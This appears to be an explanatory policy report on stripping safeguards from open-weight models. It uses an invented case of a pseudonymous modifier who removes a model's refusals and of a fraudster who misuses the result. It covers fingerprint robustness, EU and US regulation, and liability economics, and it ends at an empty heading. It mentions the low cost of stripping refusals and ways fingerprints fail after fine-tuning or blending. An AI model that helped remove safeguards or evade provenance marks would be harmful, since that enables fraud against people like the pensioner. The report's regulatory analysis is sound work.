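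### Marks placed in a model

A developer can also plant a mark before release, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can check whether a suspect model descends from the marked one. Marks added to the text as the model generates it are less useful, because people who run the model themselves can switch them off.

Researchers disagree about how well planted marks survive. *DNF* (2026) tested two established kinds, HashChain and IF, after modest further fine-tuning. HashChain disappeared completely, while IF still worked every time and also survived blending with another model. *KinGuard* (2026) tested a version of IF and found it unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly erased by blending. The new mark proposed in *KinGuard* outlasted the established ones, while those proposed in *DNF* varied in how well they withstood fine-tuning.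 The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived compression and, in most of the models tested, further fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that there is no standard test of how marks hold up when a modifier combines several changes, such as fine-tuning a model and then compressing it, as greywren and modelbarn did.

Even a mark that survived every change to the model would identify only the model, unless the developer gave each downloader a differently marked copy and knew who each downloader was. When a model is posted on a public page, everyone downloads the same file.

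### From a message back to a model

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models remember examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model could match that order only by chance. The method worked well when the researchers could query the suspect model directly, though a victim usually has only the text. In all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they queried, the odds of so strong a match arising by chance were about one in 100 million or less.

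Text alone gave much weaker results. One method looks for phrases shared with the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens, and the researchers consider it infeasible for short social media posts. Another repeats the last part of the developer's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. It worked with as few as 320 tokens, but mostly on tiny models of 3 million weights. It stopped working once the model was fine-tuned on 1 per cent as many documents as in its original training, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

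A begging message to a pensioner might contain 100 tokens. Both methods also require the developer's training records, so the police would need Norvale's help. A successful test would show that Heron or one of its descendants generated the message, but not whose copy it was.

### Proposals to attach a name in advance

Because tracing afterwards is so uncertain, some legal scholars want AI systems to be linked to a person from the start. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods or signing contracts with little supervision. They call the link between an agent's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling one agent from another well enough for the law to penalise the agent itself.

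Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. Whenever an agent acted for the company, it would present a digital certificate, which a bank or shop could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The other party would not normally see the owner's name, but investigators could obtain it. They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because the victim of a deepfake never chose to deal with an AI system, agents can present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check, with penalties for those that don't.

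The scheme could work well where an agent needs something from a business that checks registration, but it would do little about a model that only writes text on a home computer. Arbel and colleagues expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, but the fraudster already owns his computer. He also sends the messages himself, and the proposal puts no new identification duties on people acting for themselves.

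*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how criminal law applies when an AI agent arranges a crime and nobody can identify its user. In one example, the user relies on an open-source model that needs no account. Without the user or the logs, a prosecutor can't show what the user intended. The developer is also difficult to blame, since nobody can tell whether the agent malfunctioned or followed the user's instructions. The only person the police can find may be someone the agent hired online for an errand, such as renting a van, and that person is guilty only if they knew enough about the crime. Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold such people responsible anyway.

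However, hiring someone creates evidence. Krook notes that an agent needs its user's card details or login to recruit people through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. An agent that acts in the world therefore tends to leave more records than a model that writes a message for its user to send.

Krook doubts that identifiers would deter much by themselves, because a user whose agent loses its identifier can start again with a new one. He considers making users answerable for their agents, as English law makes keepers answerable for dangerous animals, and he proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. Both changes would make it easier to convict a user who is already in court, but they would not help the police find an anonymous one.

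### How the chances vary with the harm

How strongly liability deters people depends partly on q, the probability that someone who causes harm will be found and held to account. The evidence suggests where q is higher and lower, but does not support a single figure.

The chance of identifying an offender is probably substantial when the offender knows the victim personally or uses a mainstream service. If fake nude pictures of a pupil circulate at a school, there are few likely suspects, and the pictures pass through phones that the police can examine. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, which helps explain why offenders who share it on large platforms run a real risk of being identified.

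For fraud and cyberattacks, q is likely to be lower and to depend on how hard investigators try. The pensioner's transfer went to a bank account, but that account may belong to someone the fraudster recruited, or the money may have left the country within the hour. Police will do more to trace a large theft than one pensioner's savings. Investigators may be able to identify attackers abroad but not reach them, as with some of the people Microsoft named.

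q is close to zero for someone who removes a model's safeguards at home and never shares it, and for someone who makes illegal images and keeps them on a disk, unless the police seize the computer for another reason. It is only slightly higher for a careful modifier whose file causes harm after it has been copied several times.

There are no data on how often people who publish stripped models under pseudonyms are identified. Many of those in the 10a Labs survey may have broken no law that would give the police a reason to look for them. We also can't estimate q for a mass-casualty attack with a stripped model, because no such attack is known, though governments would certainly spend far more on finding the culprit than on solving a fraud. The Wisconsin and Bolton cases don't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many people have committed the same offences without attracting attention.

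## Why do safety rules miss people who modify models anonymously?

An authority can't enforce a safety rule against someone it can't find, even though the rule applies before any harm occurs.

### What a rule needs to work

A safety rule needs someone who owes the duty, a way for an authority to check whether they comply, and a penalty if they don't. With companies, authorities usually have all three. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, sent their providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU can also obtain access to a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Checking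 compliance is hard even with known companies, since the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

Greywren, the invented programmer who removed the refusals from Norvale's model Heron and published it under a pseudonym, can owe a legal duty even if nobody knows greywren's real name, just as a speed limit binds a driver with false number plates. But the AI Office would have nowhere to send its request. Because anyone can download the published model, an inspector could still test it and establish in an afternoon that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The inspector couldn't see the training examples, though, and wouldn't know about a modified model that stayed on a home computer. Nobody could collect a fine from greywren without first identifying them.

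An authority can also act against the model itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. A company that hosts its model can carry out such an order, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Who owes duties under the EU AI Act

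The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Its rules for models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a rough measure of what a model can do. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes that much compute as typical of models with one billion weights, so Heron, which has 8 billion, would probably qualify.

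The duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether free or for payment. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

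Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

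The Act exempts providers from some of these duties if they publish the weights under a free licence and earn nothing from access to them, unless the model poses systemic risk. Exempt providers need not keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that openness already makes such models fairly transparent. That makes sense for a company as easy to find as Norvale. But for an unknown publisher abroad, the exemption removes the only duty that would have given the authorities someone in the EU to contact.

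Norvale would only need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, neither of which concerns safeguards. Heron is also far too small to be presumed to pose systemic risk. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about a hundred times as many tokens as Llama 2 was trained on. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but unless it does, the Act's model rules don't require safety testing for models in the size range that 10a Labs found modifiers using most.

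### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, but the guidelines apply the term only to someone whose modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

This is far from the cheapest harmful changes. Gopal and colleagues, for example, used a stripped version of Llama 2 that cost $200. Renting a server with eight processors cost $15 to $25 an hour, so $200 would buy 8 to 13.3 hours, or 64 to 107 processor-hours.

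| | Processor-hours | Share of original training | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the stripped version | 64 to 107 | 0.004 to 0.006% | $200 |
| One-third test | 573,440 | 33.3% | $1.1 million to $1.8 million |
| Training Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | 100% | $3 million to $6 million |

The modifiers would have had to do at least 5,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Processor-hours only approximate the number of operations, because some training runs use their processors more efficiently than others, but no plausible correction would close the gap. If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest. Even with the lower substitute, the $200 modification falls short by a factor of more than 600. Direct editing involves no further training,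 so it adds almost nothing to a count of training compute.

Some modifications do exceed the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. One Llama 2 descendant that Zhu and colleagues tested had received further training on 37.5 per cent as many tokens as the original. For a model of a given size, compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so this modification would have exceeded the threshold. Training on that scale takes a substantial budget, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

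Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because harmless fine-tuning uses about as much compute as harmful fine-tuning. Improving Heron's Basque may take more compute than removing its refusals. Any threshold low enough to cover greywren would also cover almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model.

The test also misses many changes that make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

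Lawyers could argue that a modifier may become a provider even below the one-third compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats that threshold as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, the Commission might treat removing safeguards from a very powerful model as a significant change in systemic risk, however little compute it took. The Commission's own FAQ is narrower and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed a third. Neither document binds the Court of Justice, which has the final word. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the Act never clearly defines a model, which leaves doubt about whether it covers some modified models.

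Greywren might also escape because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist who gives a file away may not be engaged in one. Even if greywren counted as a provider and had signed up under a real name, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and the open-source exemption could remove most of them. Greywren would then owe a copyright policy and a summary of the examples used to remove Heron's refusals, but the Act's model rules would not require greywren to restore those refusals.

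### Adding risk to the test

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong with a modification. The scan draws on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the threshold or by introducing a major risk.

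Hacker and Holweg chose this combination after considering two simpler rules. One would treat every modification as substantial until tests showed otherwise, which fits the Act's focus on risk but burdens small firms that lack the means to test. The other would use only the compute threshold, which is clear and easy to apply but misses small changes with large effects. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer did not make the change and the organisation would not count as a provider.

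Under their test, a firm that fine-tunes a model on well-curated industrial data would usually fall outside the provider rules, but training on material known to contain hate speech would bring it within them. The test would also cover greywren, who removed Heron's refusals on purpose. But modifiers would carry out the scan themselves, and someone who removes a model's refusals in order to help fraudsters won't file a report on the risks. A regulator could run its own tests on the published file and conclude that whoever modified it had become a provider, but it couldn't notify an anonymous modifier.

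Classifying greywren as a provider would change little for a model of Heron's size. Hacker and Holweg would apply the Act's safety duties only to modifications that affect systemic risk. Other modifications would carry only the general duties. Their proposal therefore matters most for the largest open models and for companies that might unknowingly make a model more dangerous.

### Who should carry the duty

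Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to respond to risky modifications. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to prepare for what modifiers might do, or add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and existing tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness.

For direct regulation, they sketch a rule that would apply only to modifications of models that are already regulated. It would cover anyone who knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or who had other reasons to believe that a change could create an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register with an authority, describe what they had changed and why, and show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it. This rule fits the deliberate removal of safeguards much better than a compute threshold does. If Heron were a regulated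 model, greywren would plainly have to register.

Greywren could also ignore the duty for as long as nobody knew who greywren was, because registration identifies only the people who choose to register. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some modifiers may not comply if they think enforcement is unlikely, and that regulating more people would stretch an authority's resources. The duty would still have some use if an investigation later identified greywren, since a prosecutor could prove a failure to register without linking the model to any victim.

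Some rules for original developers depend more than others on knowing who modifies the model. Williams and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, monitoring what they do and limiting which changes they can make. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can do all of this, but Williams and colleagues consider many such measures impractical for open models. The developer of an open model can still test modifications before release and leave a margin of safety in its risk assessment. Norvale could remove Heron's refusals itself and see what the model does without them. It could do this without knowing who greywren is, as long as it knew that someone was likely to make the same change.

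The Commission's guidelines support the same conclusion for models with systemic risk. They place duties on those who make large-scale changes to these models, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will alter the risk. This suggests that developers should foresee smaller, more predictable changes, such as the removal of refusals.

Voluntary guidance can help a company that wants to preserve its model's safeguards, but greywren wanted to weaken them. Tort law and the related law of product liability both require a defendant. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, requiring original developers to plan for modifications, and regulating modifiers only if harm continues. To judge whether it does, they want authorities to investigate whether harmful incidents involved modified models. That will be difficult because investigators rarely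 see the model an offender used.

### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027.

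New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 120 times the estimated compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

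California's law uses the same figures for compute and revenue. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so someone who spends $200 modifying another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Some federal bills would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but neither state does.

These thresholds apply to companies that the authorities can easily identify, because training on that scale requires data centres, suppliers and a great deal of money. They exclude greywren, and Norvale too if Heron is its largest model. New York also defines a catastrophic risk by harms far larger than the pensioner's loss. These start at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

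A large company that released a frontier model openly would still have to comply, but it would have trouble learning about incidents involving modified copies on other people's computers. New York's reportable incidents include the theft of weights when it leads to death or injury, but people can download published weights without stealing them.

### Licence terms

Developers can also set their own rules in licences and terms of service. Williams and colleagues note that some of these forbid attempts to get round a model's safety features. To qualify for the open-source exemptions under the EU guidelines, a developer must generally license the model for any use, but the licence may include proportionate terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A limit on the number of monthly users, such as the one in Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, would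 rule out the exemptions.

The guidelines also let a developer verify the identity of people who download a model, provided the developer doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The developer must use the personal data only for security, because the Commission treats any other use as payment, which would end the exemptions. Norvale could therefore check every downloader's identity without losing Heron's open-source status under the Act.

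Such a check would cover only people who got the model from Norvale, and an open-source licence must let them pass it on. Norvale could require them to do so under the same terms, but the fraudster with the memory stick never agreed to any terms. The pensioner can't enforce the licence because she is not a party to it.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it assumes about identity | Effect on an anonymous modifier |
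|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on providers | Whoever places a general-purpose model on the EU market | The provider uses its own name or trademark | None, unless the modifier counts as a provider |
| EU one-third test | Modifiers who use more than a third of the original compute | Anyone working on that scale is easy to find | Stripping a model falls thousands of times short |
| Hacker and Holweg's test | Modifiers who cross the compute threshold or add a major risk | Modifiers assess their own work | A duty that nobody can enforce |
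| Registration, as Williams and colleagues propose | Modifiers who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards | Modifiers come forward | A penalty only if someone later identifies the modifier |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations | The developer is a large, visible company | None |
| Licence terms | People who accept the licence | The developer can find them | A breach with nobody to sue |

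### Modifiers who can be identified

Defenders of these rules can reply that greywren is not typical, because many modifiers are named companies with customers and something to lose. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of these clients modify models, but Microsoft knows who they are. Williams and colleagues leave a full survey of modifiers to future work, so the share that could be identified is still unclear.

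Rules can do a lot of good among such companies. A firm that has to check whether its fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a model's safeguards will often want to fix any problem it finds. Hacker and Holweg mention a model that learns from skewed demographic data and then treats some applicants for housing or car insurance unfairly. Regulators can find the firm responsible, and its customers can complain to it. Enforcement has also begun with well-known companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns events at AI companies that regulators can contact directly.

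Identifiable firms will still try to limit their duties. Hacker and Holweg expect them to arrange their work and contracts so that they don't count as providers, and advise them to do so. The one-third threshold makes this easy. A stricter test would stop firms from doing this, but it could encourage some individuals who now publish under their own names to switch to pseudonyms.

The reply is strongest for accidents and ordinary commercial use, where most modifiers want to stay within the law. It is weaker when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, because one person who publishes such a model can supply thousands of users. Many people may therefore be able to get one even if most modifiers follow the rules.

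### Rules on models and rules on uses

The AI Act contains rules on models, which apply to whoever develops, releases or modifies one, and rules on uses, which apply to whoever does a particular thing with a model. Hacker and Holweg describe a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. Using a general system for recruitment makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modifier may also take on a provider's duties when a change results in a high-risk system. Neither case depends on the amount of compute used, and the candidates know which company they applied to.

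The Omnibus added another rule on uses, a ban on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. A business that offers a nudification app can break this rule regardless of which model the app uses or who modified it. Someone who makes such images at home is harder to reach, because the authorities may learn of the images only when they circulate.

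Ordinary criminal law works in a similar way. The man who deceived the pensioner committed fraud, and a prosecutor does not have to show which model wrote his messages or who removed its safeguards. Rules on uses are therefore a better fit for common crimes such as fraud and sexual abuse, because they don't require tracing where a model came from.

Their main drawback is that they often take effect late. Police can arrest a fraudster after the first few victims and still protect the next ones, but an arrest after a biological attack would come too late for thousands of people. Rules on models are therefore easier to justify for rare and very severe harms, especially because the models most likely to enable such harms come from large developers whom the authorities can identify. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds all count the compute used to train a model, and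 that none imposes a duty on running it. They therefore do not cover the period between release and harm.

A rule on uses, too, can be enforced only against an identifiable person, in this case the user. The Act's duties on users of AI systems apply mainly to professionals and usually don't cover a private individual at home. Fraud law covers the man with the memory stick, but the police would still have to find him.

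## Why does liability deter less when the wrongdoer cannot be found?

Liability deters people less when they are unlikely to be found and held to account. It also deters them less when they couldn't afford to pay.

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of the economic theory on this question. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they will face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Anonymity makes a lawsuit less likely. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examined "judgment-proof" people, who have too few assets to pay the damages a court would award.

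### Care, assets and the chance of getting away

Let x be the amount someone spends on care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of care, and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. More care makes harm less likely, so p(x) falls as x rises. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected loss:

x + p(x)L

The best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. The person who might cause the harm, whom economists call the injurer, faces a different sum. Let W be the injurer's assets, and let q be the chance of being held to account, as before. The injurer then minimises

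x + q p(x) min(L, W)

where min(L, W) means the smaller of the loss and the injurer's assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, combine the two problems in this way. The formula assumes strict liability, under which injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. It also assumes that they care only about their average costs.

Suppose someone plans to publish a modified model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. Testing the model and adding safeguards would cost $50,000 and cut that chance to 1 per cent. The expected harm would fall by $100,000, from $200,000 to $100,000, so the work is worth its cost to society.

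A modifier with ample assets who is certain to face a claim would pay $50,000 for testing because it saves $100,000 in liability. If the chance of facing a claim is q, testing saves the modifier only q times $100,000, which covers its cost only if q is at least 0.5. If q is 0.1, testing saves $10,000, and a purely self-interested modifier skips it.

Suppose the modifier owns $200,000 and can't lose more than that, however great the harm. Taking care lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point. This reduces the modifier's expected loss by $2,000 if identification is certain, and by $200 if the probability of identification, q, is 0.1.

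| Modifier's assets | q | Damages if held liable | What the modifier saves by taking care | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 1 | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Ample | 0.5 | $10 million | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| Ample | 0.1 | $10 million | $10,000 | No |
| Ample | 0.1 | $100 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 1 | $10 million | $2,000 | No |
| $200,000 | 0.1 | $10 million | $200 | No |
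| $200,000 | 0.1 | $100 million | $200 | No |

Anonymity and lack of assets therefore weaken deterrence separately, and fixing one does not fix the other. Even if the authorities could identify every modifier, the one with $200,000 would gain only $2,000 from spending $50,000. If the same modifier inherited a fortune but remained as hard to find, the gain would be $10,000, still less than the $50,000 spent.

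In this simple case, owning $200,000 when the possible loss is $10 million weakens the incentive to take precautions exactly as much as a 2 per cent chance of identification would. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this equivalence does not hold in other cases. Suppose a precaution would leave the chance of harm at 2 per cent but halve the damage to $5 million. The modifier with $200,000 would lose everything if harm occurred, with or without the precaution, and so would gain nothing from it. A rich modifier with a 10 per cent chance of being identified would save $10,000 in expected liability.

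Money spent on care also reduces what a victim can later collect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that this can lead injurers to take too much care if they have substantial assets but not quite enough to pay damages in full. This is unlikely to matter for greywren, whose assets are probably worth far less than the cost of the harm the stripped version of Heron could do.

Liability also affects whether people do something risky at all. A modifier who has $200,000 and a q of 0.1, and who publishes without any testing, faces an expected bill of $400, although the expected harm is $200,000. Anyone who values the attention or satisfaction of publishing at more than $400 will go ahead. For greywren, the decision whether to publish matters more than the level of care, since the purpose of the project was to remove the refusals.

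Shavell built his model for accidents, but the man who deceived the pensioner intended the harm and profited from it. Repayment alone gives him no reason to stop, because if he steals $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of having to repay it, he keeps $18,000 on average.

### Multiplying the damages

The textbook response to a low q is to charge more to those who do face a claim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages above the actual harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula multiplies the harm by 1/q. In an example from *Deterrence and Damages*, a violation has a 25 per cent chance of being punished, so the ideal penalty is four times the harm.

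With a q of 0.1, the multiplier is ten. A wealthy modifier then risks paying $100 million, so care saves an expected $100,000 and the incentive is fully restored. The modifier with $200,000 still saves only $200, because a court couldn't collect even the original $10 million. The larger award makes the testing worthwhile only for a modifier with at least $50 million.

Courts would also have to know q, which nobody has measured for pseudonymous modifiers. If a court assumed 0.1 when the true figure was 0.02, and so multiplied the award by ten, even a wealthy modifier would reduce their expected liability by only $20,000 by spending $50,000. If q were 0.001, the right award would be $10 billion, more than almost anyone could pay. Large awards also give people a stronger reason to hide, which lowers q further.

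Multipliers therefore work best against large companies that sometimes escape detection. Such a company can pay ten times the harm, and a court may have some evidence of how often similar conduct comes to light. Multipliers work poorly against an individual with a throwaway account and modest savings, who probably could not pay the larger award and whose chance of being identified is hard to estimate.

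### Remedies for a lack of assets

People with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear. The law can make insurance compulsory, and premiums then make people take account of the harm they risk causing. But Shavell warns that if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, compulsory cover may make those customers less careful, because they no longer risk losing their own assets.

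Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep the poorest injurers out of a risky activity, but it would also exclude people who could have paid for the average harm they cause. The law can also hold someone connected with the injurer liable, as when an employer is liable for harm its staff cause. Shavell notes that extending liability this way reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

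Most of these remedies assume that the authorities know who the injurer is. No agency can check whether greywren has insurance or enough savings to pay damages, and an insurer would be unlikely to cover someone known only by a username. Extending liability to someone easier to find, such as Norvale, could avoid this problem, but Norvale had no control over what greywren did at home.

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, which is why Shavell includes criminal penalties among the remedies, while noting that they are costly for society. They threaten the fraudster more than a claim for damages does. However, the expected sentence also depends on q, so criminal law makes up for a lack of assets much better than for anonymity.

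### Liability for carelessness

Under negligence law, injurers pay only if they were careless. Shavell found that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care frees them from all liability. In the example, a wealthy modifier who pays for the testing avoids the whole expected liability of $200,000 rather than half of it. Testing would then be worthwhile once q reached 0.25.

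Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that this advantage depends on an unrealistic assumption. Courts normally don't make careless people pay for harm that would have happened anyway. In the example, half the expected harm would occur even with testing, so a careless modifier expects to pay only for the other half. Care again saves $100,000, and the required q returns to 0.5.

Safety rules can make up for some of these weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that combining regulation with liability is generally best, because regulators don't know enough about risks, and some wrongdoers escape lawsuits or can't pay. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone inadequate for the most advanced AI and in some respects perverse, and recommends that government institutions or neutral experts ensure developers investigate and reduce risks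 properly. Such oversight could work for Norvale but not for greywren.

### What a victim must prove

The variable q covers every step from identifying the injurer to winning the case, so a weak legal claim lowers it, as anonymity does. In an American negligence case, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

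To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the connection is close enough for a court to consider it fair to make the defendant pay. The pensioner would struggle with both if she sued Norvale. The fraudster could have written his messages without a model, or with a different one. Her loss is also separated from Norvale's release by greywren's modification, modelbarn's republication, the friend with the memory stick and the fraud itself.

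Another problem is that she lost only money. American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, although there are exceptions. That rule doesn't block her fraud claim, but that claim is against the man she can't find.

Manufacturers are often not liable for physical injuries caused by a product that someone else later modified. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand by reaching through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change. Removing a model's refusals is much like cutting that hole, so the decision would help Norvale.

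Other decisions are less favourable to manufacturers. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), the New York court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety guard. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case, Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan (1995), which said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A victim could rely on that reasoning, since people have removed the safeguards of open models within days of release. A duty to warn would do little for the pensioner, who never used Heron and so would never have seen the warning.

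A stranger's crime can also break the causal link between someone's conduct and a harm, so American courts often decline to hold one person liable for harm that another inflicted deliberately. They are more willing to impose liability when the conduct was careless because such a crime was likely, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries. Norvale's liability would therefore depend on how likely serious misuse was and what it could reasonably have done about it. Whether developers should be liable even if they were careful is a separate question.

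How far product law applies to software is also unsettled. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, count torts among the areas that lawmakers may need to rethink for generative AI. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American law gives software a general exemption from liability. Section 230, a federal provision, protects website owners from liability for what their users post, but it does not cover software as such.

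*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that courts will often be unable to separate a person's contribution from an AI system's. It proposes replacing the search for a cause with strict or no-fault schemes for particular companies or sectors. Victims would no longer have to argue about causation, but the schemes would still need funding, and an anonymous modifier would not pay into them.

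### Fine-tuning as a change in capability

Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model will do, how risky it is and which uses it suits. Greywren's work taught Heron nothing new, but it fits that description because it stopped Heron from refusing to help with fraud.

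The liability that Zhang proposes has five elements:

- Responsibility depends on who was able to control the model's capabilities.
- The modifier has a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, which changes as circumstances do.
- Separate liability rules apply to the training data.
- An objective test decides whether the modifier should have foreseen that the model's capabilities would expand.
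- The modifier must disclose risks and keep records.

Zhang thinks the EU is already moving in this direction, and that China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for attributing harm to people who modify models but no specific way of doing so. The proposal would make the most difference where companies fine-tune models for customers. If a company's medical chatbot gave dangerous advice after fine-tuning, its training data and records would help a court decide whether the company or the original developer was responsible.

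Greywren could ignore the duty to keep records as easily as any other duty. Tying responsibility to control could also leave victims worse off, because it moves the blame from Norvale to a person nobody can identify. That may well be fair to Norvale, but it weakens the victim's claim against a company that could pay and strengthens the claim against someone who never will.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill for US states that would classify an AI system as a frontier model based on what it can do after fine-tuning as well as its initial design. A developer could not avoid that classification by pointing to the system's modest abilities at release if fine-tuning could greatly extend them.

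### The EU's new product liability rules

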